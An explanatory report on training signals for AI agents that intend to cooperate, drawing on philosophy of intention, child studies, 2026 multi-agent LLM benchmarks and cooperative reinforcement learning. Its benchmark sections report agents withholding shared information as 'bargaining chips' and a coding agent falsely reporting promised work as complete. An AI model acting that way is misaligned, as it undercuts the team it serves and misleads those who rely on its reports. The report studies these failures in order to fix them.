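# Training signals for teaching agents to intend to cooperate

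## What it means to intend to cooperate, and how agents are trained

Machine learning research on cooperation, both among artificial agents and between them and people, takes much of its vocabulary from the philosophy of action and developmental psychology. It studies situated agents, which act in a particular setting, see only part of it, and affect others who act there. Examples include game characters, warehouse robots, and language models that write code together. Developers commonly train such agents by scoring the results of their work, but an agent can score well without trying to help its partner, the human or artificial agent it works with.

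Suppose two trained agents play separate runs of the same kitchen game, each with a partner. The onions are at one end of the kitchen and the stoves are at the other, and the team earns a point for every soup it serves before time runs out. The first agent carries onions to the counter and hands them to its partner, who stands by a stove. The second fetches its own onions, cooks and serves alone, and avoids its partner as it would any moving obstacle, while the partner makes what soup it can. Both teams score five points.

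Three words that people often use interchangeably help to describe the difference. Coordination means that actions fit together in time and space. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) gives the example of drivers in ordinary traffic, who coordinate but whom nobody would call a team. Collaboration adds a division of labour towards one product, so a worker on an assembly line collaborates even if he never looks at the next station. Cooperation means giving something up so that someone else benefits, a definition that *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) takes from evolutionary theory. The agent that dodges its partner only coordinates, while the agent that hands over onions does all three. Its help counts as cooperation because each trip to the counter takes time that it could have spent on its own soup.

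The evolutionary definition of cooperation covers acts but not aims. A cook who happens to drop an onion within a partner's reach meets it, because the cook loses something and the partner benefits. A cooperative intention is a lasting commitment to a shared goal that leads the agent to support its partner's part and adjust to it.

### Intention as commitment

The best-known formal account of such a commitment comes from Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*. An agent may want many things at once and drop any of them on a whim. To intend something is to have chosen it and to stay with the choice, and Cohen and Levesque pin this down by stating when an agent may let go. In the version that Levesque and his co-authors use, an agent has a persistent goal *p* if it believes that *p* is false now, wants *p* to become true, and goes on wanting it until it believes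 one of the following:

- *p* is true;
- *p* will never be true;
- *q*, the reason for pursuing *p*, no longer holds.

An agent intends an action when it has a persistent goal of having done the action while believing throughout that it was doing it, which rules out success by accident. Levesque and colleagues themselves call this commitment fanatical, and say a better treatment would let an agent drop a goal that conflicts with a more important one.

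A 1994 overview of the theory, *Cohen and Levesque*, lists seven properties that any reasonable account of intention should have. Two matter for the kitchen. The first is that agents track whether their intentions succeed and tend to try again after a failure. The second is that agents need not intend all the side effects they expect. Suppose the solitary cook carries two onions at a time and always leaves the spare on the counter, where its partner uses it. The cook may foresee that this helps its partner, but it will not go back for another onion if the spare rolls away.

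### Acting together

A joint intention is more than two individual intentions, each conditional on the other. Levesque and colleagues illustrate this with a convoy of two cars. Driver A leads and driver B follows until B knows the way home, and each intends to do his part as long as the other does. If A makes an unexpected turn, B may conclude that A is lost and make other plans. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may assume that B now knows the way and drive on. The convoy can break up even when both drivers are considerate, because each has to guess why the other did something odd.

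Their repair changes what a team member owes the others once the goal looks finished or hopeless. Two agents have a joint commitment to *p* when they mutually believe that *p* is false and that both want it, and when each can rely on the other to have at least a "weak goal" regarding *p*. An agent has a weak goal if it still pursues *p*, or if it has privately found *p* to be true or impossible and aims to make that common knowledge. The commitment lasts until both agree that *p* is true, that it is impossible, or that the reason for pursuing it is gone. An agent may therefore stop working on a hopeless task, but it must still try to tell the others. The theory also predicts that an agent who has done its part and sees its partner in difficulty will want to redo its own part so that the joint task succeeds. The theory assumes that the agents can always reach mutual belief eventually, but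 many situated agents have a narrow view and no reliable channel for messages.

The philosopher Michael Bratman approached the matter from the way people plan. His *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992) gives conditions that have become standard:

- mutual responsiveness: each participant responds to the intentions and actions of the other;
- commitment to the joint activity: each intends the activity itself, and not merely its own contribution;
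- commitment to mutual support: each will help the other to play its role.

Three decades later Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, derived much the same behaviour from ordinary individual planning. In his example of a trip to Boston, each traveller intends that they go together, and that they go partly because of the other's intention, which rules out forcing the other into the trunk of the car. Each also intends that their detailed plans mesh and that they respond to one another along the way. Each intention will persist, other things equal, if and only if the other's does, and all of this is largely out in the open. These conditions give each traveller a reason to help the other without a separate rule of kindness. If I intend that *we* travel, and I know that you cannot manage your luggage, then carrying it is a means to something I already intend, and neglecting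 it would be irrational by my own standards.

Bratman requires each partner's intention to last only as long as the other's. This condition seems vulnerable to the convoy problem, because a partner who falsely believes the other has quit could end a sound partnership. Openness between the partners reduces that danger while they can observe each other. Levesque and colleagues go further and make the duty to report part of the commitment.

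Philosophers also disagree about whether sharing an intention creates obligations between people. Margaret Gilbert holds that a joint commitment entitles each party to rebuke the other for not playing its role, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Shared Intentionality* entry follows her view. Bratman replies that a string quartet whose members all disclaim any obligation can still play together. His position is more convenient for training agents because it describes how joint work is organised without first settling whether a machine can have obligations.

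Developmental psychology offers evidence that the components of intending to cooperate can occur separately. In *Understanding and sharing intentions*, Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) define shared intentionality as taking part in activities with shared goals and jointly coordinated plans, and they propose that the motivation for it is unique to humans. They imagine a child and an adult building a tower of blocks. The child may ignore the adult and stack her own blocks, she may merely take turns, or the two may have formed a goal of building the tower together. These can look alike at a glance. In the fullest form, each participant has both roles in mind, so either could swap places or help. Observations they cite suggest that at around nine months infants begin to prompt an adult who has stopped playing, and that from about fourteen months some also perform the adult's turn for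 him. They say only that such behaviour "might suggest" an understanding of both roles.

### Four marks of a cooperative intention

An outsider cannot inspect a commitment directly, especially in a neural network, but the accounts above imply four signs of one in an agent's behavior.

1. *The agent keeps to the joint goal when a solo route opens.* A second pot becomes free, and the cook could now serve soups faster alone. A committed cook goes on supplying its partner, or settles a new plan with the partner first.
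2. *It adjusts to the partner's plan.* If the partner moves to the other stove, the onions go to the other stove.
3. *It helps when the partner is stuck.* It clears a blocked path or repeats a handover that failed, even though its own part was already complete.
4. *It warns before it withdraws.* When the onions run out or another job calls it away, the agent makes this known while the partner can still change course.

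An agent can meet all of these marks and still abandon a joint task that has become hopeless. On Levesque and colleagues' account, an agent that discovers its partner cannot do its part may refuse to do its own, since half of a joint action is often useless, like lifting only one end of a piano. An agent that never left a hopeless task would also be a poor partner.

The marks are evidence of an intention but do not prove one. Levesque and colleagues concede that their theory gives no criteria for recognising true commitment or avoiding deception. Each mark also has a simpler explanation. An agent may stay with the joint task because it never learned the solo route, and it may send a warning because it is scripted to send one at a fixed time.

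Experiments with children ran into the same difficulty. Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), in *Cooperative activities in young children and chimpanzees*, had an adult partner stop in the middle of four joint activities. Every child, aged 18 to 24 months, tried at least once to bring him back, and none of the three chimpanzees ever did. The children's attempts could reflect commitment to a shared goal, but a child who only needed help would call the adult back too. Warneken, Gräfenhain and Tomasello (2012), in *Collaborative partner or social tool?*, later described this criterion as relatively weak. Signs of an intention to cooperate are stronger evidence when they appear together, and stronger still when simpler explanations predict different behaviour.

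### Helping for its own sake and helping for gain

Two agents can show all four marks and still differ in why they cooperate. Cooperation is terminal when the partner's or the group's success counts in itself, and instrumental when helping serves some other goal of the agent's. Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees and young children*, provide an example. Semi-free-ranging chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human to the same degree as human infants did, whether or not the experimenters rewarded them. Had the help stopped along with the reward, it would have been instrumental to the reward. That it continued counts in favour of a terminal motive, though a hidden aim, such as keeping on good terms with humans, could produce the same result. (Set beside the 2006 study, the result also hints that an animal can be ready to help and still show no interest in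 a joint goal, but the earlier sample was only three chimpanzees.)

Bratman's account allows for both motives, since his travellers may share an intention to go to Boston together for different reasons. An instrumental cooperator can therefore be fully committed for as long as its reason lasts. In terms of the persistent goal, the condition *q* that its commitment depends on is easier to remove. This matters in training because the two motives lead to different behaviour when helping stops benefiting the agent, so experiments that separate them have to create that situation.

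An agent's cooperation isn't necessarily instrumental just because a reward produced it. The reward explains how the agent learned to cooperate, but we would still need to find out what the trained agent pursues and under what conditions it would stop cooperating. Similarly, an adult who was praised as a child for telling the truth may value honesty for its own sake.

### What "intention" means for a trained network

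This report uses "intention" without assuming that agents have an inner life. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses "understands" to refer to the representations an agent maintains and the actions it produces, not to humanlike subjective comprehension. Tomasello and colleagues begin their model of intentional action with a thermostat, which has a target temperature, a way to change the room's temperature and a way to sense the result. The thermostat has a goal in this thin sense but no intention, because by their definition an intention requires choosing a plan of action and committing to it.

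For a trained network, an intention can mean a stable disposition that explains behaviour across changed circumstances. Bratman's account of shared intention in humans gives this reading some support. On his account, interlocking dispositions to track a partner's role and respond to it may be enough to justify attributing the elaborate contents of a shared intention to people, even if they don't consciously rehearse those contents. He also claims only that his conditions are sufficient for acting together, so a different mechanism could also make it possible.

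Changing an agent's circumstances helps distinguish an intention to cooperate from a fixed habit. If an agent always places an onion on the third tile of the counter, then "it places onions on the third tile" and "it supplies its partner" predict the same actions in the training kitchen. The predictions differ once the partner moves to another counter. If the agent follows the partner there, and does so again when the ingredient or the partner changes, attributing an intention to it begins to explain behavior that the tile rule cannot. There is no sharp threshold for how many changes are enough, and the agent may have the disposition within one range of conditions but not outside it.

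A human partner's impression of an agent also doesn't establish whether the agent intends to cooperate. Attig and colleagues argue that people need to perceive an artificial partner as pursuing goals, at least minimally, before they feel part of a team with it. Their claim is about human experience, and people could have that experience with an agent that helps purely out of habit.

### Training and its signals

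Most of the agents in question learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives scores, and changes so as to score higher. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, or into a probability for each available action. In a neural network the adjustable numbers called weights determine the policy. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, such as one timed round in the kitchen. A reward is a number that the agent receives at a step of the episode, and the return is the total, often with a discount on later rewards:

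G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ is the reward at the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Over many episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that tend to precede higher returns more probable.

Both kitchen agents finish with a team score of five. If that score is the only reward and arrives at the end of rounds of equal length, their returns are identical, so the reward doesn't favour the agent that cooperated more by passing the onions. It is also hard to work out how much each agent and each action contributed to the result, a problem called credit assignment, because a single score after several hundred steps gives little information about which steps earned it.

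Developers often supply the training partner through self-play, in which copies of the same policy play all the roles. This avoids the expense of recruiting human volunteers, but the agent then practises only with partners that share its habits.

Trainers can draw on four kinds of signal.

| Signal | What it observes | Who supplies it | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | The final result of an episode | The task's scoring rule, or a judge of the finished work | At the end of the episode |
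| Process signal | A particular action or message during the episode | A rule written by the designer, a human evaluator or a trained model | At that step, or in a later review that scores the step |
| Intent annotation | What an agent was trying to do at a given moment | The agent itself, its partner, an outside observer or a model | At that moment, or afterwards from a recording |
| Interaction trace | What all participants saw, did and said, in order of time | Logging software, from the conduct of agents and people | Step by step, with training usually later |

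A single handover looks different in each row. Suppose that at step 40 the agent puts an onion on the counter and its partner picks it up. The outcome reward reflects this only if it changes the number of soups. A process signal can add a fraction of a point at step 40, whatever the agent intended. An intent annotation can label the action as supplying the partner or as clearing the agent's hands, and the annotator may be wrong. The trace includes the onion, the pick-up and everything around them, including whether the partner had just turned towards the counter. It doesn't include a judgement of these events, so a trainer must still decide whether the agent should imitate the trace, predict from it, or learn from scores computed from it.

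## Finding out what an agent lacks before choosing a signal

An agent that leaves its partner short of onions may never have learned to put one where the partner can reach it, or it may hand onions over reliably in some rounds and keep them in others. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen actions that the agent tries, so a bonus for handovers teaches nothing to an agent that never makes one. That agent needs demonstrations, or an easier kitchen where it will hand over an onion by chance. An agent that already knows how to hand over onions would gain little from demonstrations, but the bonus might be enough for it.

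An agent lacks competence when it cannot do its part of the joint work, and it lacks willingness when it can but doesn't. Willingness here is judged by comparing the help an agent gives with the help it has shown it can give, and it need not involve any feeling about the partner. A low team score can result from either problem. To tell them apart, an experimenter can take over one half of the exchange and watch how the agent handles the other.

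### A task in which helping costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built such an experiment for language models. Ten agents play for 20 rounds, each starting with its own set of pieces from a total of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales data. Every agent always has two open tasks, each needing four particular pieces. On its turn, an agent can ask others for pieces, send copies of pieces it holds, and submit any task for which it has all four. It can take as many of these actions as it likes. A sender keeps its own copy, and a public directory lists who holds what.

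A finished task pays $10,000 to the agent that submits it, and a new task takes its place. If agent *i* submits nᵢ tasks at price r, its own earnings and the group's revenue are

Rᵢ = r·nᵢ  and  W = R₁ + R₂ + … + R₁₀

Sending a piece can raise the receiver's earnings but never changes the sender's. Every agent is instructed to maximise W: "Maximize the system's overall revenue. Cooperate with the other agents to achieve this goal." A purely selfish agent would be indifferent to requests, while an agent that followed its instructions would answer all of them. Even perfect conduct here would fall short of the evolutionary definition of cooperation, which requires that the helper gives something up. Yadav and colleagues deliberately chose this easy case, and they expect their results to understate the failures of real deployments, where messages take time and agents have competing interests.

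The ceiling comes from a simple program that requests every missing piece, answers every request truthfully and submits at once. It asks in one round and submits in the next, so in 20 rounds, 10 agents with 2 tasks each should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. The program averaged 204 because copies of the pieces spread and agents come to hold more of what they need.

The eight language models all date from 2025. Each model had five runs and controlled all ten agents in each run. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 161 tasks on average, or 78.9% of the ceiling. OpenAI's o3 finished 34, or 16.9%, while o3-mini, a weaker model from the same company, finished 103. Across the eight models, performance had almost no correlation with general capability (r = 0.16), which Yadav and colleagues measured using ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers. Eight models are too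 few to rule out a moderate relationship, but o3's score shows that a capable model can do very badly at a task that a short program solves.

### Automating one half of the exchange

The team score doesn't show whether o3's agents asked for the wrong things, forgot to submit, or ignored one another, so Yadav and colleagues reran the task with software doing part of the agents' work.

- *Requests automated.* In every round, software asks the listed holders for each agent's missing pieces. The agents answer requests and submit tasks, so poor asking can no longer explain a low score. This condition is meant to isolate willingness.
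- *Fulfilment automated.* Software answers every request truthfully. The agents ask and submit, and nobody can withhold anything, so a low score points to a lack of competence.

The results, as percentages of the ceiling, were:

| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Fulfilment automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
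| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

When software answered every request, o3 came close to the ceiling, so it could work out what to ask for and when to submit. When software made the requests instead, o3 stayed at 15.2%. The normal score is a poor guide to training. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are only eight points apart in normal play, so a trainer who saw only those scores might train both the same way. But GPT-5-mini does well when others' help is guaranteed, while Gemini 2.5 Flash does well when it only has to give help.

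Automating requests does not fully isolate willingness to share, because agents must still submit their own tasks. Yadav and colleagues also recorded "pipeline efficiency", the percentage of tasks an agent submits once it holds every piece. For o3 this was 100% with fulfilment automated and 42.6% with requests automated. In the second case, o3 agents left more than half of their completable tasks unsubmitted. This hurt the agents themselves, and reluctance to share cannot explain it.

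### Why o3-mini did worse with its requests automated

In normal play, o3-mini truthfully answered 94.6% of requests. Automating the requests left it with less to do, so it should have done at least as well as before, but its performance fell from 50.4% of the ceiling to 17.2%. Yadav and colleagues count it among the models that fail at cooperation, though their other measurements suggest that it may have been overwhelmed.

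The response rate is the fraction of incoming requests that an agent answers. In normal play, o3-mini's agents exchanged 4.4 messages per finished task, compared with 7.7 for the perfect program, so each agent had few requests to answer. When requests are automated, they go to all the listed holders and are repeated every round until the piece arrives. With this change, the response rate fell to 76.5%, and pipeline efficiency fell from 95.4% to 60.7%. Multiplying the average messages per task by the average number of tasks gives roughly 450 messages in normal play and 820 with automated requests. If that estimate is right, the agents exchanged more messages under automation but finished about a third as many tasks, so they seem more likely to have lost track of requests than to have refused them.

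A simple follow-up would automate the requests but send only one for each missing piece. If o3-mini's performance recovered, the volume of requests was the problem, and rewarding generosity would be the wrong fix.

### What the agents wrote before acting

The prompt also required every agent to write "private thoughts" explaining its plan for the turn. Yadav and colleagues searched the wording of 8,807 of these, from 45 runs, and counted a thought as "hard defection" if it mentioned withholding, leverage or bargaining power, or putting the agent's own tasks first. They left out phrases such as "wait for", which may be innocent. By this count, 39.3% of o3's thoughts were hard defection, compared with 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip".

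Yadav and colleagues conclude that the unwilling models failed deliberately, and they find the language of trade striking because the task has no market. But the prompt places the agents in a company and shows each one a board of everyone's revenue in dollars, with its own line marked, which a model could easily take for a competition. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that written reasoning may rationalise a choice the model made for other reasons.

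Still, the results from o3's thoughts and the automation experiment are consistent, which makes a lack of willingness more plausible for o3. The results conflict for o3-mini, since only 0.1% of its thoughts counted as hard defection. Those thoughts seem to come from a different set of runs, which averaged 27 finished tasks, compared with 103 in the normal-play runs. But even in those poor runs, o3-mini hardly ever wrote about holding anything back.

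### Three cheap remedies

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes to the task, without training any of the models.

- *An explicit protocol.* The prompt spells out the steps: request everything you need, send what others ask for, and submit as soon as you can.
- *A sender bonus.* An agent earns $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece it shares. Duplicates don't count, so an agent cannot profit by sending the same piece again.
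- *Limited visibility.* Agents no longer see one another's revenue, public system notices, or their own earlier private thoughts.

The average number of finished tasks changed as follows:

| Model | Normal play | Explicit protocol | Sender bonus | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 | 162.8 | 161.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 | 125.8 | 112.2 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 | 123.0 | 133.0 |
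| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 166.4 | 137.3 | 118.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 156.8 | 137.3 | 117.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 64.4 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 | 100.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 19.4 | 14.2 | 25.2 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, as one would expect of an agent that could share but hadn't been doing so. Even then, o3 reached only about half the ceiling. More sharing was only part of the improvement, since o3's response rate rose only from 60.1% to 68.6%, while its pipeline efficiency rose from 44.6% to 77.4%.

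Yadav and colleagues summarise their results by matching protocols to models that lack competence and bonuses to models that lack willingness. GPT-5-mini is an exception, because it appeared unwilling in the automation experiment, yet the protocol helped it more than the bonus did. Perhaps it was unsure what an instruction to cooperate required, and would have shared if told plainly. For o3-mini, the bonus produced the smallest of the three gains, which is further reason to doubt that the model was unwilling.

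Limited visibility raised GPT-4.1-mini's output from only 12 tasks to 25, while Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15%. Yadav and colleagues suggest that seeing other agents' revenue provokes rivalry in some models and helps other models coordinate. Because the condition hides three things at once, the results cannot show which one mattered. Sonnet 4's results also varied so much between runs that its decline may be noise.

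A trainer can use the protocol and the bonus as easy tests of what an agent lacks. If one sentence of instruction fixes the problem, a new reward may be unnecessary. If only the bonus fixes it, the agent probably already had the ability to help, but the bonus may not give it any other reason to do so.

### Coding agents that work well alone

Writing software together takes many actions, rather than the one needed to send a fact, and each partner has to rely on work it may be unable to see. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with 652 tasks from 12 open-source code libraries. In each task, two agents each add one feature to the same program. The features are compatible but usually require changes to overlapping code. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features, and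 the pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. For comparison, a single agent implements both features.

Agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025, succeeded at about 25% of the tasks in pairs, roughly half their solo rate. Khatua and colleagues add two comparisons in the later conference version. On tasks where each agent could implement its own feature, pairs of the best models still failed about half the time, so weak coding cannot be the whole explanation. Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under constraints in which agents solved three out of ten, so tasks can succeed when the work is split.

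The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, and for most models this substantially reduced the number of merge conflicts, where two sets of changes clash. Yet it made no significant difference to success. Khatua and colleagues explain that agreeing on *where* each agent will edit is different from agreeing on *what* the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines without trouble but failed because they never discussed which parameter values to use. Rewarding agents for avoiding merge conflicts might therefore teach them to stay out of each other's way, like the cook who steers around its partner, without teaching them to agree on what the code should do.

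To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and sorted them by cause:

- *Expectation* (42%). An agent hears what its partner is doing and carries on as if that work did not exist.
- *Commitment* (32%). An agent doesn't do what it promised. One promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported it complete, but the merged code contained no such check.
- *Communication* (26%). An agent leaves a question unanswered, or fails to pass on what its partner needs to know.

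These categories describe what went wrong between the partners, but not whether the agent was unable or unwilling to cooperate. An agent that breaks a promise may have lost track of it or may have dropped it for something else. Levesque and colleagues expect a partner who gives up to warn the other, and a false report of completion does the opposite. To find out why an agent breaks its promises, one could remind it of a promise just before it submits its work. If it then keeps the promise, it probably needs help keeping track more than it needs a motive.

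Khatua and colleagues also suspect that earlier training contributes to the expectation failures, because it teaches models to be wary of claims they cannot check, such as a partner's report about a separate copy of the code. The researchers did not test this hypothesis.

Some successful pairs, by contrast, confirmed who would do what, reserved exact ranges of lines, or offered the partner a choice between fully specified plans, all without prompting. Khatua and colleagues take these runs as a sign that the ability already exists, and say the challenge is "not teaching agents new coordination skills but making existing ones reliable". The examples are rare, and they do not establish that an agent could do the same on a harder task. Even rare examples are useful for reinforcement learning, though, because they give the algorithm behavior to reinforce.

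### Newer models and better surroundings

Results from 2026 suggest that these pairs' environment lacked some of what they needed. In May, the benchmark's site, CooperBench (2026), reported results for GPT-5.5 on the full set of tasks. A single agent succeeded at 56% of the tasks, and two agents succeeded at 51% when they shared a version-control system, which let each fetch the other's changes. The deficit was now five percentage points, although the different set-up rules out a direct comparison with the January figures. The shared system also led to a new failure in 32% of pairs, where both agents submitted identical changes because they had copied from each other until only one of the two features was left.

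A more structured team scored 61%, better than the single agent. One agent led and merged the work, and both agents shared a task list and scratchpad. On a subset of about 50 tasks, the team's successes fell from 31 to 20 without the task list and to 15 without the scratchpad.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, went further by having agents turn recurring problems into rules that software applies to later work, such as a required review whenever someone changes a shared interface. The models' weights stayed fixed. Their system solved 371 of 469 tasks. They had excluded the benchmark's other 183 tasks as broken, which suggests that earlier success rates are too low, although single agents and pairs faced the same faulty tasks. On 47 tasks that allowed a same-model comparison, Relic solved 28 and a single agent solved 26.

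The same caution applies to agents that act in physical or simulated spaces. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a benchmark of joint planning for such agents, coordination improved when one policy received every agent's observations, while messages between separate agents closed only part of the gap. No reward can teach an agent to respond to information it cannot get, so it makes sense to try a wider view or a shared tool before designing a new signal.

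### Seeing the problem and acting on it

Competence includes noticing that someone needs help, and an agent that is willing and otherwise able to help may still fail to notice. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 240 tasks in which a scripted teammate creates a problem, for instance by holding back a key fact. They score a model only on tasks it can solve alone with full information, so a failure can't simply mean that the task was too hard. Gemini 4 Argon, the best model at its default setting, scored 96.8% with a well-behaved teammate and 76.6% with the one that creates a problem.

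Wu and colleagues then checked whether the models had recognised the problem before they failed. Across all the models, 45% of 5,094 failures came after the model had named or questioned the problem in a message. This is a lower bound, since a model may notice something and not mention it. The share varied greatly with the kind of problem, and was only 12% when the team needed someone to take the initiative, such as by helping a struggling colleague. In an earlier round with six models, a model that noticed such a need acted on it in 73 of 76 runs. Rewarding these agents for helping would have targeted the wrong problem, because they already helped when they saw the need.

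Models failed differently in negotiations, where a teammate pressed for its own split of some supplies and threatened to walk away. The flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic asked about the teammate's needs in 99% of runs, but they accepted its weaker offer in 81% and reached the best deal for the team in only 14%. More reasoning effort made models give in more often. Rewarding agreeableness could make this worse, so a trainer would do better here to score the deal's value to the whole team.

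None of these experiments trained an agent with a new reward, so we can only infer from how the signals work which one suits each gap.

| Symptom | Likely gap | Signal that could address it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does badly even when its partner grants every request | Competence at its own part | Interaction traces of skilled play to imitate, then outcome reward |
| It does well when help is guaranteed, but ignores requests it could easily answer | Willingness | Process signal for help given, or outcome reward that counts the partner's results |
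| It answers a few requests well and falls behind when many arrive | Keeping track under load | Outcome reward in practice rounds that gradually become busier |
| It hears the partner's plan and acts as if it hadn't | Expectations about the partner | Interaction traces from which to predict the partner's next step, with intent annotations |
| It reports work as done that it has not done | Commitment | Process signal that checks each promise against the work |
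| It sends many messages but leaves questions unanswered | Communication | Process signal for messages the partner can use |
| It never mentions a need that it would have met | Noticing | Intent annotations that mark what the partner was trying to do and where it was stuck |
| It sees the problem and gives in to a worse plan | Holding to the joint goal | Outcome reward for the whole team's result, with none for agreement |
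| It coordinates well once it has a shared task list or a wider view | Access to information | None until the setting has been improved |

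## What a shared outcome reward teaches and what it leaves out

Most developers who want agents to work together start by giving every member of the team the same score, based on the team's result. In the kitchen, both cooks earn a point for each soup served, whoever made it. Researchers call a task with this kind of reward "fully cooperative" because the best outcome for one agent is the best for all. The term describes the reward, not the agents' behavior, and they may still act like the solo cook who steers around its partner.

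### The case for scoring the result

A shared outcome reward is cheap. A program can count soups or run software tests millions of times, and nobody has to watch the episodes. The reward is also hard to dispute. Two people may disagree about whether an agent was right to hand over an onion at step 40, but they will rarely disagree about how many soups the team served. (The scoring rule itself can be faulty, as the broken tasks in CooperBench show.)

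A shared reward for soups also leaves the agents free to find their own method, which may be better than the one the trainer had in mind. A trainer who rewards handovers instead has already decided that handovers are the right way to run this kitchen, and will get them even where carrying the onion straight to the pot is quicker.

Agents can learn to coordinate from a shared outcome reward alone. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) had two agents repeatedly choose between two actions. Both earned 10 if their choices matched and nothing otherwise. The agents used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings, usually picks the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another. Even when neither agent could see what the other chose, the pairs quickly settled on matching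 choices, reaching each of the two possible matches in about half of the trials. Fulda and Ventura, in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, list larger examples from other laboratories, in which separate learners learned to make a six-legged robot walk, balance the load on a network, and push a box together.

In the matching game, agents that try to cooperate and fail miss the reward of 10 but receive no further penalty. Learning becomes much harder when a failed attempt leaves agents worse off than not trying.

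### Exploration and the climbing game

Claus and Boutilier built a second game, the climbing game, that shows the difficulty in nine numbers. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the payoff in the matching cell:

| | Partner chooses 1 | Partner chooses 2 | Partner chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent chooses 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent chooses 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

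The best result, 11, requires both to choose action 1. Early in training neither has learned anything yet, so each faces a partner that chooses more or less at random. The agent's average payoffs are then:

- action 1: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 ≈ −6.3
- action 2: (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 ≈ −5.7
- action 3: (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 ≈ 1.7

The only action that can ever yield 11 looks like the worst of the three. Action 3 also has the best average for the partner, so both drift towards it and earn 5. From there they improve one change at a time:

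1. While the partner keeps choosing action 3, the agent occasionally tries action 2, earns 6 instead of 5, and switches.
2. The partner now faces an agent that chooses action 2. It finds that its own action 2 earns 7, and it switches too.
3. Neither can now gain by changing alone. The agent would get −30 from action 1 and 0 from action 3, and the partner would get −30 and 6.

The pair stays at 7, a resting point that game theorists call an equilibrium. The payoff of 11 is also an equilibrium, but the agents can get there from 7 only if both switch actions at once. If each agent picks at random in one round out of ten and otherwise plays action 2, they will both play action 1 about once in 900 rounds. An agent that tries action 1 will find the other playing action 2 about 28 times out of 30, and will lose 30 points each time.

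A partner that chooses action 1 only some of the time does not help much either. Suppose the partner chooses action 1 with probability p and action 2 otherwise. The agent's action 1 then earns 11p − 30(1 − p) on average, which is 41p − 30, while its action 3 earns 0 in either case. So action 1 becomes worth choosing only when p is above 30/41, or about 73%. The partner's threshold is higher, about 77%, so neither agent gains by switching to action 1 until the other already chooses it most of the time.

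Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, call this the shadowed equilibrium problem. They define an equilibrium as shadowed by another pair of choices if the worst payoff from departing alone is lower at the equilibrium than at the other pair. In the climbing game, an agent that departs alone from either equilibrium can receive -30, while the worst payoff from departing alone when both choose action 3 is 0. Both equilibria are therefore shadowed by the pair in which both agents choose action 3, even though the agents would not stay there.

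Handing over onions is risky in a similar way. An agent that brings onions to the counter wastes its trips if its partner hasn't learned to collect them, and a partner that waits at the stove serves nothing if no onions come. Cooking alone works fairly well whatever the other agent does. An agent may therefore give up on handovers long before it meets a partner that would make them worthwhile.

How an agent treats failed attempts makes a large difference. In tests by Matignon and colleagues, ordinary Q-learners found the payoff of 11 in 16% of trials, even with exploration settings tuned for the best results. An optimistic variant, which records the best reward each action has ever brought and ignores the penalties, found it every time. Ignoring the penalties amounts to assuming that the agent's partner will eventually do its part.

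Optimism works badly when rewards are noisy. Suppose the two second actions gave a reward of 14 half the time and 0 otherwise. The average would still be 7, but the optimistic agent would remember the 14 and prefer it to the reliable 11. When Matignon and colleagues made some of the rewards random, the optimistic variant succeeded in only 7% of trials. A method that adjusts its optimism to how often an action's best reward recurs succeeded in every trial, but its success rate fell to 58% in a fully random version of the game.

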